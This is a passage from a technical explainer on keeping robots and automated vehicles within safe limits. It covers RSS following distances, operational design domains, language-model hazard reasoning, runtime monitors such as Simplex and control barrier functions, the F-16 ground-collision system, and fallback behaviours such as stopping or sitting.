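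When a second policy carried a bowl instead of a grocery item, the same 10-millimeter margin reduced hazards only from 9.4% to 6.2%. Cao and colleagues conclude that engineers should retune the margin when the load changes. They measured hazards by distance in a simulator that doesn't model electricity, so the percentages don't predict how many real batteries would short-circuit.

### How far behind should a car stay?

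The sorting arm's margin depends on its own brakes, but a car's margin also depends on what other drivers do. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a set of formal driving rules for automated cars that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. Its best-known rule gives the minimum distance between a car and the vehicle ahead:

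d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / 2b_r − v_f² / 2b_f

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The first two terms give the distance the rear car travels while responding, assuming pessimistically that it accelerates at its maximum rate a throughout. The third term is its braking distance from the speed it has then reached, if it brakes at b_r. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while braking at b_f, the hardest braking the rear car has to expect. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

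Suppose both cars travel at 30 meters per second, or 108 kilometers per hour. The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, might accelerate at 2 meters per second squared, and then brakes at 4. The front car might brake at 8. The formula gives 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.3, or about 79 meters.

The rule also requires a response when the gap falls below d. The rear car has the response time ρ to begin braking, and must then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the formal theory, describes each rule as a condition paired with a proper response. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a rear car following this rule never hits the front car, as long as the front car doesn't brake harder than b_f or drive backward.

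The proof works for any values of the parameters, but the distance changes a great deal.

| Change to the example | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 79 m |
| The front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 60 m |
| The rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 39 m |
| The rear car needs 1 second to respond | 103 m |
| The front car could stop instantly | 135 m |

Mathematics can't determine which row is right. In the 2022 account, b_r is the hardest braking that is still comfortable, and people have to decide what counts as comfortable. The rear car also can't detect how well the front car's brakes work. If a regulator sets b_f at 6 and a car ahead brakes at 8, the proof no longer applies and the cars may crash. If the regulator assumes that any car could stop instantly, the required gaps become too long for normal traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values,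 which makes sense because other road users share the risk.

The rules formalize the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. They are meant to keep an automated car from causing a crash, not to keep it out of every crash. Ruling out every crash would mean leaving the car parked, because a car boxed in on a highway can't escape if another car swerves into it.

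The rules in an envelope also must not contradict each other. In the single-lane case, a car can calculate the proper response to each nearby vehicle separately and obey the strictest limit on acceleration. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this would fail if another rule required a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind. A car between a tailgater and a braking truck would then have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

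### The outer boundary

The 79-meter figure is valid only if the rear car can brake at 4 meters per second squared, which may not be possible on ice. Every limit depends on conditions like this. For automated vehicles, engineers collect them in an operational design domain, which describes the places, conditions and uses a system is designed for. The standard definition, quoted in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), includes "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions" and features of the road and traffic. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) explains that a car must trigger a fallback when it can no longer meet the requirements of its domain.

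The domain is the outer boundary of the envelope. The detailed limits on speed and distance apply inside it. A robot outside the domain has no permission to continue its task, even if it would satisfy all of those limits.

Whoever writes a domain has to decide how to treat unlisted conditions. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes OpenODD, an industry format with two modes. In restrictive mode, the domain excludes any condition the writer did not specify, and in permissive mode it includes all such conditions. If the writer forgot about fog, a restrictive domain keeps the car out of fog, while a permissive one lets it drive on. Restrictive mode suits approval in advance because it excludes conditions nobody has approved, but it also stops the car for harmless conditions the writer forgot to list.

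A domain specification is only part of an envelope. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) points out that these specifications describe where a car should work but generally omit what it must be able to do there. A learned policy creates another gap because, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes, the boundaries engineers write for a whole system don't always match those of the data its learned parts depend on. For example, a domain defined as "daylight" includes low winter sun, even if the training images contain none.

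Regulators now expect manufacturers to write these boundaries down. In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Three months earlier, the law firm Sidley wrote in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft emphasized defining the operational design domain. The draft also required manufacturers to show, in a safety case, that they had identified the hazards and tested the system enough for its intended scope.

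### Limits that depend on tasks and meaning

Some rules apply to a whole skill, such as grasping an object. In the framework by Qin and colleagues, each skill has a machine-readable manifest. The grasping manifest requires that the object is visible and the arm is ready, rates the risk as medium, and lists "release and retract" as the way to undo the action. Rules take the form "if this condition holds, allow, modify, deny or escalate". A modified request goes ahead with tighter settings, so the same grasp might run at full speed in simulation and more slowly and gently near people.

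In the simulated trials, the few unauthorized requests that got past these rules typically used a permitted skill in the wrong setting. Once a movement was under way, the system detected 73.5% of speed violations but only 24.8% of cases where a person came too close. The researchers set the detection probabilities themselves, so these figures are weak evidence of how real sensors would perform. The rate for people was low because the monitor responded to them only when the robot's settings described the space as shared. The same problem could easily occur in a real factory if somebody walked into an area labeled as empty, because the rule meant to protect them would be switched off.

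This approach also requires a robot that works through separate, named skills. Many learned policies never issue a "grasp" request that a rule could inspect. For robots that run such policies, Qin and colleagues suggest limiting the movement itself, for instance by capping the gripper's speed or setting boundaries on the workspace.

A limit such as "don't carry liquids over electronics" is harder still to write. The robot has to recognize what is in the cup, work out which objects are electronic, and turn "over" into a region of space. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024), Brunke, Zhang and colleagues described a system that built a labeled 3D map of the scene and asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would be unsafe to hold the cup above, under or around each object. If "above the laptop" was unsafe, the system extended the laptop's shape upward into a column and kept the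 gripper out of it. The system also used GPT-4o to decide whether the robot should approach an object slowly and whether it could tilt the cup.

In tests where a human operator steered a real robot arm with an ordinary collision filter, the robot broke these rules in 65% of time steps when it carried water near books, and in 42% when a laptop was also there. With the new filter, it never broke them. But the researchers measured violations against rules their own system had generated, so a hazard the model overlooked would not count. In a separate test with more than 50 known constraints, the model found 99% of them, but only 60% of the constraints it proposed were correct. The team had adjusted its questions until the accuracy was satisfactory, so accuracy might be lower in a new kitchen.

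In *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026) gave the model a picture of the scene as well as the task. The model rejects some tasks outright, such as putting a metal cup in a microwave. For other tasks, it fills in a short form for each hazard, such as "cup, laptop, spill hazard, avoid above", and software turns the form into a region to avoid. Across six simulated tasks, the robot finished safely in 81.4% of runs, compared with 51.7% for plain obstacle avoidance.

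The system needed the picture to avoid rejecting tasks the robot could do safely. Every version rejected all 96 tasks that were dangerous however the robot moved. But a version with only a written description of the scene also rejected 83 of 93 tasks that the robot could have done safely by taking another route, and 58 of 90 tasks with no hazard. The version with the picture and the forms rejected none of the tasks in either group.

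The forms had mixed effects. They reduced the share of hazards that GPT-4o missed from 25.0% to 7.5%, but raised the share that Gemini 3.1 Pro missed from 0.7% to 23.6%. GPT-6 missed 3.8% with the forms and 2.5% without them. A stronger model helps, but an owner would still have to test the combination of model and form.

Even when the model understands the hazard, the resulting limit can be wrong. The system by Sosa Guzmán and colleagues takes one picture before the robot starts, so if somebody then moves the laptop, the forbidden column stays where it was. Its forms can express five spatial relations but nothing about time or earlier actions, so they can't state that a cutting board is unsafe because raw meat was on it a minute ago. Formal logic can express the order of events, but Gao and colleagues warn that even a perfectly verified formula gives the wrong answer if the robot misidentifies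 the objects in it.

If a model in one of these systems writes new limits when it sees the room, the owner has approved a method for producing limits without seeing the limits themselves. A cautious owner could let the model add restrictions but not let it loosen any limit that a person has set.

### Too tight and too loose

A limit must be tight enough to prevent harm but loose enough to allow useful work. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues tested a filter in a task where a robot moved a dripping raw steak. Compared with plain obstacle avoidance, the filter raised safe completion from zero to 57.6% but lowered overall completion from 100% to 75.8%.

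The battery results show how to weigh such a trade-off. Per 100 episodes, the filter that backed away prevented about 25 hazards and reduced completed tasks by about 2. It is worth using unless a completed task is worth more than 12 avoided hazards, which few reasonable owners would claim. The filter that held still prevented about 23 hazards but reduced completed tasks by 30. It beats having no filter only if a completed task is worth less than about three-quarters of an avoided hazard, and reasonable owners could disagree about that.

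Needless stops add up quickly when a margin is too wide. Cao and colleagues calculated that on benches with lower terminals, a 40-millimeter margin would have led the either-terminal rule to reject 41.9% of the policy's commands and the both-terminals rule to reject 3.7%.

Tight limits can also become a safety problem, because people find ways around them. Uber, for example, delayed hard braking to cope with false alarms. Qin and colleagues recommend tracking which legitimate requests the rules reject, by skill and by setting. An owner can then correct the rule that causes needless stops without changing the rest of the envelope.

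## How does a runtime monitor keep a learned controller inside the envelope?

A learned policy can command any movement the motors can make, including movements outside the envelope. Engineers handle this with runtime assurance, in which an independent monitor checks a controller during operation and corrects or replaces it before it breaks a limit. They can build the monitor without understanding how the policy chooses its commands.

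### The Simplex architecture

Most of these designs descend from the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues described in 1998 as a safe way to upgrade control software on a running machine. Sha made the more general case for it in 2001. The architecture pairs an advanced controller, which normally runs the machine, with a simpler fallback that engineers have verified. A switching rule gives control to the fallback when the advanced controller could soon cause a violation.

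On the sorting arm, the learned policy would be the advanced controller, and the fallback would be a program that brakes every joint. Only the braking program and the switching rule have to be correct for the arm to stay inside its cell. Engineers can analyze those two far more thoroughly than a network with billions of parameters.

The monitor also has to be independent of the policy. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical robot approaching a partly hidden obstacle. The robot's internal model loses track of the obstacle and predicts a clear path, so the planner chooses that path. When the error becomes apparent, it may be too late to stop. A monitor that relied on the same internal model would have allowed the movement too.

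### Why the monitor has to act early

The simplest monitor, which would check whether the next command takes the robot over the limit, can act too late because physical machines have inertia, as Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*.

The distance a robot needs to stop is the sorting arm's margin without the allowance for measurement error. Braking from speed v at a constant rate a takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so it covers v²/2a. With a delay t before the brakes take effect,

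stopping distance = v·t + v²/2a

At 1 meter per second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking of 2 meters per second squared, the robot needs 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35 meters to stop. At 50 hertz, it moves 2 centimeters per control cycle, so a monitor that checks only the next position would first intervene when the robot is 2 centimeters from the edge of the envelope. The robot would cross the edge at full speed, before the brakes took effect, and stop 33 centimeters past it.

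If a person has to start the braking, the delay is much longer. With the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds from the driving experiments, the robot travels 2.72 meters before it starts to slow, even if the brakes respond instantly. Braking takes another 0.25 meters in both cases, which brings the total with a person to 2.97 meters. Because nearly all of that distance comes from the person's reaction time, better brakes would do little to make human intervention practical.

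Some monitors for ordinary software intervene only when the next event would break a rule. In their survey *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) warn that this may be too late for a learning system, because its surroundings can force it into a violation that no later correction can prevent.

### Computing the recoverable set

To act in time, the monitor has to check whether the robot is in the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback can still prevent a violation. For the robot approaching an edge, a state is a pair of numbers, the distance d and the speed v. The state is recoverable if the stopping distance is no more than d. Solving for speed gives the fastest recoverable approach:

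v = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2a·d)

With 20 centimeters left, the robot in the example can stop from 0.72 meters per second but no faster.

Most robots are too complex for a formula like this, so reachability analysis finds the set numerically. In a common version, a computer divides the possible states into a grid and marks those that break a limit. It then marks each state from which every available command leads to a marked state, and repeats this until there are no more to mark. From any unmarked state, at least one sequence of commands keeps the robot within its limits. To find the recoverable set of a particular fallback, the computer considers only that fallback's commands.

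The distinction matters because different fallbacks can rescue a robot from different states. In *Policy Library CBF*, Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot moving at 2 meters per second that could accelerate or brake at only 0.5 meters per second squared. It needs 4 meters to stop, but it can move half a meter sideways in 1.4 seconds, while traveling 2.8 meters forward. If it is 3 meters from a box and has to move half a meter sideways to get past, it must swerve, because it can't stop in time. If it is 5 meters from a wider box and has to move 2 meters sideways, it must stop, because it would reach the box before it had moved far enough.

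Kim and colleagues could compute the full set for that robot because its state has only four variables. A grid with 100 values for each variable has 100 million points. A drone's state typically has 12 variables, for its position, orientation and rates of motion, so the same grid would have 10²⁴ points, more than any computer could store. Engineers can simplify the model or approximate the set, but they have to leave out some recoverable states to be sure of excluding all the dangerous ones.

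### Limiting the speed of approach

A control barrier function avoids computing the whole set. It is a quantity h that measures how much room the robot has left, positive inside the limit and zero at it. The filter allows h to shrink only at a rate proportional to what remains:

rate of change of h ≥ −γ·h

The gain γ sets how quickly the robot may approach the edge of the envelope. If h is the distance to the edge and v is the approach speed, h changes at a rate of −v, so the condition becomes v ≤ γ·h. With a gain of 2 per second and 0.2 meters left, the cap is 0.4 meters per second. If the policy outputs a command of 0.7, the filter cuts it to 0.4, while a command of 0.3 passes unchanged.

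The speed cap falls as the robot approaches the edge. A robot that always moves at the cap has 2.7 centimeters left after one second and 0.4 centimeters after two, and mathematically it never reaches the edge.

With several motors, many different commands satisfy the condition. The filter solves a small optimization problem in each control cycle to find the allowed command nearest to the one the policy proposed:

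minimize ‖u − u_policy‖² over all commands u that satisfy the condition

Suppose the policy outputs a command of 0.7 meters per second toward the edge and 0.3 along it. The nearest allowed command is 0.4 toward the edge and still 0.3 along it, so the robot slides along the edge and can continue its work. Switching to a braking fallback would have stopped both movements.

The gain has to suit the brakes. This table compares the speed caps for two gains with the fastest speed from which the example robot can stop.

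| Distance left | Fastest recoverable speed | Cap with a gain of 2 | Cap with a gain of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | 0.29 m/s | 0.10 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| 0.10 m | 0.46 m/s | 0.20 m/s | 0.40 m/s |
| 0.20 m | 0.72 m/s | 0.40 m/s | 0.80 m/s |
| 0.35 m | 1.00 m/s | 0.70 m/s | 1.40 m/s |
| 0.50 m | 1.23 m/s | 1.00 m/s | 2.00 m/s |

A gain of 2 is safe at all these distances but slows the robot more than necessary. At 20 centimeters, the robot could just have stopped in time from the requested 0.7 meters per second, but the filter still reduced the speed. A gain of 4 slows the robot less near the edge, but at 20 centimeters or more, it allows speeds from which the robot can't stop in time. The formula for the cap doesn't include the delay or the braking rate, so an engineer couldn't tell from the formula alone that the gain was too high.

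One remedy is to include the stopping distance in h, so that h reaches zero when the robot can only just stop. This works well for one robot and one edge. For complex machines, Kim and colleagues note that a valid function is generally difficult to find. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method that uses only simple linear functions, which are easy to compute but have to be overly conservative to be safe.

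### Shields for discrete actions

When a robot chooses from a short list of actions, such as "pick", "wait" or "go to the next room", a shield can enforce rules on its choices. A program computes the shield from a formal safety rule and a model of how the surroundings can respond. The program treats the problem as a game against the surroundings and keeps every action after which the robot can still avoid ever breaking the rule.

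For example, a delivery cart might travel along a corridor of equal squares with a charger at one end. Each move uses one unit of charge, and the cart must never run out of charge away from the charger. If the cart is four squares away with five units, moving one square farther would leave it five squares away with four units, one too few to get back, so the shield blocks the move. With six units, the shield allows the same move because the cart would have just enough charge to return.

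Könighofer and colleagues describe two places to put a shield. A post-shield replaces an unsafe action after the policy has chosen it, while a pre-shield removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. With a pre-shield, the policy picks its own alternative, which may serve the task better than a post-shield's replacement, but this works only if the policy can choose from a restricted list of actions.

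A probabilistic shield computes the chance that each action will lead to a safety violation and blocks the action if that chance is above a threshold, so an owner has to decide how much risk is acceptable. One team in the survey wrote 43 safety rules for 31 Atari games and built shields that checked a limited number of steps ahead. This produced the safest game-playing agents available at the time.

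A shield must cover every state the robot can reach, so it can become too large to compute or store. Könighofer and colleagues also describe a version that analyzes only the next few decisions while the system runs. This analysis has no guaranteed finishing time, so it suits a cart that can wait at a junction better than a robot in mid-stride.

### Checking the fallback while the robot runs

The original Simplex architecture requires a fallback that engineers have proved safe beforehand. For a complicated machine this proof can be as hard as the problem it was meant to avoid. The Black-Box Simplex architecture by Mehmood and colleagues replaces the proof with a check in every control cycle:

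1. The policy proposes the next command.
2. A backup planner adds a sequence of commands that should bring the machine to safety afterwards.
3. The monitor simulates the whole sequence. If no step breaks a limit and the machine can stay safe indefinitely at the end, the monitor stores the sequence and the machine carries out the first command.
4. If the sequence fails the check, or the check takes too long, the machine carries out the next command from the last sequence that passed.

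The monitor therefore always holds a plan that has passed its check and replaces it only with another that has passed. Mehmood and colleagues prove from this that the machine stays safe whatever the policy and the planner propose. The proof requires a safe initial plan and a correct check, and the check depends on an accurate model of the machine.

A monitor that rejected every command would also satisfy this theorem, so a second theorem shows that the policy keeps full control if all its commands are recoverable and the planner and monitor never miss a safe plan that exists. When these conditions fail, the monitor overrides the policy more often than necessary. Engineers can track overrides with the intervention rate, the share of control cycles in which the monitor changes or blocks a command, but the rate alone doesn't show which interventions were needless.

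In one simulation, 12 robots starting on a circle had to cross to the opposite side. The monitor rejected the proposed commands ten times, and all 12 arrived without colliding. The closest pair came within 1.724 units of each other, and the minimum allowed was 1.7.

A second simulation used F-16 fighters and a collision-avoidance program based on neural networks. The original program was designed for encounters between two aircraft, and with three it let a pair come within 175 feet of each other. The Black-Box monitor, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the original program kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while the monitor let them get as close as 1,600 feet. The monitor changed their routes much less because it intervened only when a simulated plan failed.

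With 15 aircraft, the minimum separation was 1,500.5 feet, and the aircraft flew in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed. The monitor let them come within half a foot of the 1,500-foot limit, so the limit itself must include enough room for any error in the model.

The monitor has to finish its checks in time. Calculations for seven robots, allowing for uncertain positions or outside disturbances, took about 1.5 to 2 milliseconds on a laptop. The aircraft simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. At that speed, one processor would need about 8 seconds to simulate half a minute of flight for 15 aircraft, but the controller chose a new maneuver every two seconds. The monitor would need faster code or several processors to protect real aircraft this way.

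### A library of fallbacks

The best fallback maneuver depends on the situation, since braking works poorly on ice and retreating works poorly in a corridor when something faster is coming. Kim and colleagues at the University of Michigan and Toyota therefore use a filter with a library of maneuvers. In each control cycle, the filter simulates every maneuver for a few seconds and discards those that would break a limit. Each remaining maneuver gives a control barrier function, which determines a range of allowed commands. The filter selects the maneuver with the widest range and then finds the allowed command nearest to the one the policy proposed.

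The filter keeps the selected maneuver available, but the robot doesn't carry it out. If the policy's command is already in the range, the robot continues with its task.

One set of simulations took place in a hospital with 50 people walking about. Two or three stretchers came down a narrow corridor at 3 meters per second, faster than the robot's top speed of 2.85. They left no room to pass, so the robot had to wait in a side room before continuing. In another task, a car had to avoid obstacles on a patch of black ice. With all four wheels braking, a car at 10 meters per second needs about 5 meters to stop on the dry road in the simulation and about 20 on the ice. The other two tasks involved drones among moving obstacles.

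Each filter had 100 runs per task. The table gives the number that failed.

| Simulated task | Library filter | Same library, smallest correction | Best filter with one fallback | Library filter's average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital corridor | 14 | 99 | 86 | 8.0 ms |
| Icy road | 0 | 34 | 14 | 5.9 ms |
| Drone in a warehouse | 0 | 82 | 68 | 23.4 ms |
| Drone with a more realistic flight model | 0 | 16 | 1 | 2.5 ms |

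The library's advantage over a single fallback came partly from the maneuvers each filter was given. In the corridor, the single-fallback filters could only retrace the robot's route, while the library included a maneuver for entering nearby rooms. Anyone who had foreseen the stretchers could have given the single-fallback filters a better maneuver. In the last task, one retreating maneuver did almost as well as the whole library.

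The second column is stronger evidence because both filters had the same maneuvers available. The version that always made the smallest correction to the policy's command failed in 99 of the 100 corridor runs. Kim and colleagues suggest that it tended to keep the robot on its planned route until the robot had no time or space left to escape. Cao and colleagues found a similar result in their battery experiments, where the smallest acceptable correction left many more hazards than backing away. A filter that interferes as little as possible may leave the robot with fewer options later.

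In the warehouse, increasing the drone's escape directions from four to 64 reduced failures from 8 in 100 runs to none, while the average computing time rose only from 13.5 to 23.4 milliseconds. Zero failures in 100 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

Kim and colleagues also ran the filter on a small wheeled rover and a custom-built drone. The rover drove between the corners of a 4-by-3-meter area for three minutes, steering around three people who were walking through it. On the rover, the filter checked 50 maneuvers and was set to send commands 20 times a second. The drone ran the filter on its onboard computer, but the obstacles it avoided were virtual. Both machines got their positions from a motion-capture system in the room, which a robot in a hospital wouldn't have. These tests show that the filter is fast enough for real hardware, but they are too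 short to give a failure rate.

The filter's guarantee is also weaker than that of Black-Box Simplex. A maneuver that is safe for the next three seconds may end in front of a wall. If no maneuver passes, the filter uses the one that comes closest, which may not work. Kim and colleagues prove lasting safety only for a library of certified fallbacks, and only if the model and limits don't change. Their simulations deliberately changed the conditions, so the proof doesn't cover the tests in which the filter did best.

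### Choosing between the methods

The methods differ mainly in how much engineers have to work out before the robot starts.

| Method | What engineers have to supply | Computing cost | How cautious it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | A proven fallback and switching rule | Low while running, with most of the analysis done beforehand | Replaces the whole command, even if a small correction would do |
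| Reachability analysis | A model of the robot and the worst disturbances | Very high beforehand for complex robots, then a quick lookup | Least cautious, if the model is accurate |
| Control barrier function | A valid measure of the room left, and a suitable gain | One small optimization per cycle | Often slows the robot early |
| Shield | A finite list of states and actions, and a formal rule | High beforehand, or hard to predict while running | Blocks only what it must, if the list is detailed enough |
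| Black-Box Simplex | An accurate model, a backup planner and one safe plan to start from | Simulates a complete plan every cycle | Blocks good commands when the planner misses a way out |
| Policy library | An accurate model and a varied set of maneuvers | Simulates every maneuver every cycle | Depends on the library, and looks only a few seconds ahead |

Computing time affects safety because it adds to the delay t in the stopping distance. On the icy road, a rival filter with several fallbacks also had no failures, but it took an average of 494 milliseconds per cycle. A car at 10 meters per second travels almost 5 meters in that time, compared with 6 centimeters in the library filter's 5.9 milliseconds. The car's main controller updated every 50 milliseconds, so the slower filter couldn't have kept up on a real road. A filter that is fast on average can still have slow cycles, and a monitor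 has to meet its deadline in every cycle.

For the sorting arm, the stopping-distance formula is probably enough. The edge of the cell doesn't move and the arm can safely stop, so a monitor that an engineer can check by hand is worth some lost speed. A library makes more sense for a robot moving through a crowd, because stopping isn't always safe there. Engineers can also combine methods, with a shield for the choice of task and a control barrier function for the movement.

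### The ground-collision system on the F-16

The US Air Force has used a runtime monitor called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on its F-16 fighters since late 2014. It guards against errors by a pilot rather than a learned policy, but its design closely resembles Simplex. The pilot takes the place of the advanced controller, and the fallback is a fixed recovery maneuver.

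According to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with an onboard digital terrain map. If a crash is likely, it first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, climbs at 5 g and then returns control. *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, adds that the maneuver starts at the last instant and that the pilot can override it.

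Airman Magazine describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. His jet fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet in seconds. His instructor, in another aircraft, repeatedly called on him to recover. With less than four seconds to impact, he could not have regained consciousness in time, and the system pulled the jet out of the dive.

A warning can't help an unconscious pilot and may not help a confused one. The design paper *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* argues that any further large reduction in accidents would require systems that take control as well as warn. Mark Skoog of NASA recalls in Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight* that fighter pilots asked for this. They told him that if they had only split seconds left, they obviously didn't understand the situation, and he should take them out of the loop.

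The system had saved 12 F-16s and three F-22s according to the latest dated official count, which The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) attributes to the Air Force Safety Center in April 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a lower total of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division put the total at at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The F-16 total is the same as in 2022, so either the system has had no confirmed F-16 saves since then or the company is repeating an old number.

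Israel is buying the system for its F-16s, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the U.S. Navy will install it on the Super Hornet and the Growler. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes an expansion and upgrade of the F-16 version.

The designers of the ground collision avoidance system (GCAS) ranked three requirements. First, the system must do no harm, which includes never exceeding the limits of the aircraft or the pilot. Second, it must not interfere with low-level flying, air combat or close formation. Third, it must prevent collisions with the ground. FAA VAIL Project's *gcas introduction* explains that the system gives no benefit if pilots switch it off, and that constant needless climbs could distract or disorient them. The system does nothing unless it can reliably determine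 that the danger is real and that acting would help.

Waiting until the last instant avoids most needless climbs, because a pilot who is flying low on purpose will usually have pulled up by then. But it leaves little room for error, so the recovery maneuver has to be very reliable. Airman Magazine reports that the system performed 1,670 automatic climbs in 103 test flights without a failure. If those tests were typical of real emergencies, the failure rate is probably below 0.2%.

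Most robots shouldn't copy the fighter's rule of doing nothing when unsure. That rule suits a fighter because a sudden climb out of a close formation can hit another aircraft, and the pilot is usually awake and competent. An unnecessary stop by the sorting arm usually delays work by only a few seconds, and the learned policy controlling the arm may be wrong in ways nobody has tested. The arm's monitor should therefore stop it when the scanner gives an unclear reading. A robot sharing a heavy load with a worker needs a more careful rule, because a sudden stop could injure the worker.

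## What should a robot do when it reaches the limit?

A monitor can intervene in time and still cause an injury if the fallback is wrong for the situation. Stopping suits many machines, but cutting the power to a walking robot makes it fall, and a car that stops in a traffic lane can block an ambulance. The safety of an envelope therefore depends on its fallback, and whoever approves the envelope has to ask what the fallback needs to work.

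### Stopping is not always safe

| Machine | What happens if the power goes off | A better fallback | What that fallback needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolted-down arm | Brakes lock the joints, but the gripper may drop its load | Brake to a standstill and keep gripping | Working brakes and a grip that holds without power |
| Car in traffic | It coasts to a stop wherever it happens to be | Pull over, or stop in the lane | Knowledge of what is around and under the car |
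| Aircraft | An airplane glides, and a quadrotor drops | Climb, circle, hover or land | Enough energy, and a known position |
| Walking robot | It collapses | Stand still, or sit down and then switch off | Balance control, power for a few more seconds and a clear floor |

The arm is the easiest case because it can brake without a camera or judgment. But an arm that locks with someone's hand underneath keeps the hand trapped, and an arm holding an instrument inside a patient needs yet another rule.

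Pulling over is much more demanding than braking in the lane. The car has to find a gap, change lanes and recognize a safe place to stop, which requires nearly everything that ordinary driving does. This makes it a poor fallback when the car's sensors have failed. Engineers can prepare several fallbacks and rank them by how much equipment each one needs, so that a car with working sensors pulls over and a car without them brakes in its lane. The monitor has to act while at least one fallback can still bring the robot to safety.

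### Robots that fall over

Machinery standards classify stops by what happens to the power. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the power on. Category 0 is often the safest choice for a saw, but it is a bad choice for a two-legged robot, which can fall when it loses power.

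A falling robot gives a person almost no time to help. If a rigid robot's center of mass is at height l and it leans by a small angle θ₀ when its balance control fails, the lean grows as

θ(t) = θ₀ · cosh(t / √(l/g))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With the center of mass at 0.9 meters, √(l/g) is about 0.3 seconds, so a lean of 1 degree becomes 30 degrees in about 1.2 seconds. That is less than half the average takeover time in the driving experiments. A robot whose joints go slack would probably come down sooner. If it topples stiffly, a robot 1.7 meters tall can hit somebody 1.7 meters away.

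An early version of Digit, a humanoid made by the American company Agility Robotics, would fall if it lost communication with its external safety controller, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. Engineers later put a safety controller inside the robot and added a category 1 stop, which also works when the connection drops. This stop keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Agility still kept every deployed robot behind physical barriers.

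In September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, a robot intended to work near people without barriers. According to the launch announcement, quoted in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026), the robot responds to people by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". The company's technology chief said the response depends on the kind of human presence the robot detects.

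Sitting is a sensible fallback for a humanoid because it lowers the center of mass, and a seated robot is much less likely to fall when the power goes off. But sitting down takes time. If it took 2 seconds, a visitor walking toward the robot at 1.5 meters per second would cover 3 meters before the robot was down. To finish before the visitor came within 1.7 meters, the robot would have to detect them 4.7 meters away. Tangermann describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as somebody comes around a corner, where a robot is least likely to detect a person from that far away.

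*Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours of operation. Earlier models needed barriers, so those hours are weak evidence about how safely the robots work without them. The Digit 5 is due to start shipping in 2027. A manager will be able to stop one with a handheld pendant, according to *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026). The pendant may help when a robot is wandering toward the wrong aisle, but not when it has started to topple.

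Buyers can't yet check a self-balancing robot against an international standard written for it. According to the proposal for one, which the British trade association MTA has published, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and the standards for industrial robots don't address the risks of moving around. The planned standard, ISO 25785-1, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". By June 2026 it had reached the committee draft stage, with consultation under way, according to ISO. National standards bodies still have to vote on a later draft before publication. The German standards body DIN lists a planned European version, with work starting in January 2026.

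The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't settle what a humanoid should do in a shop or a home. A planned second part will cover how owners integrate the robots into their sites. Agility is helping to write the standard, which gives the committee the benefit of its practical experience but also gives a manufacturer a say in the rules for its own product.

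### The minimal risk condition

A driverless car's fallback should end in a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip can't continue. The term comes from SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation. A car parked on a side street clearly meets the definition, but it's debatable whether a car stopped in an intersection does.

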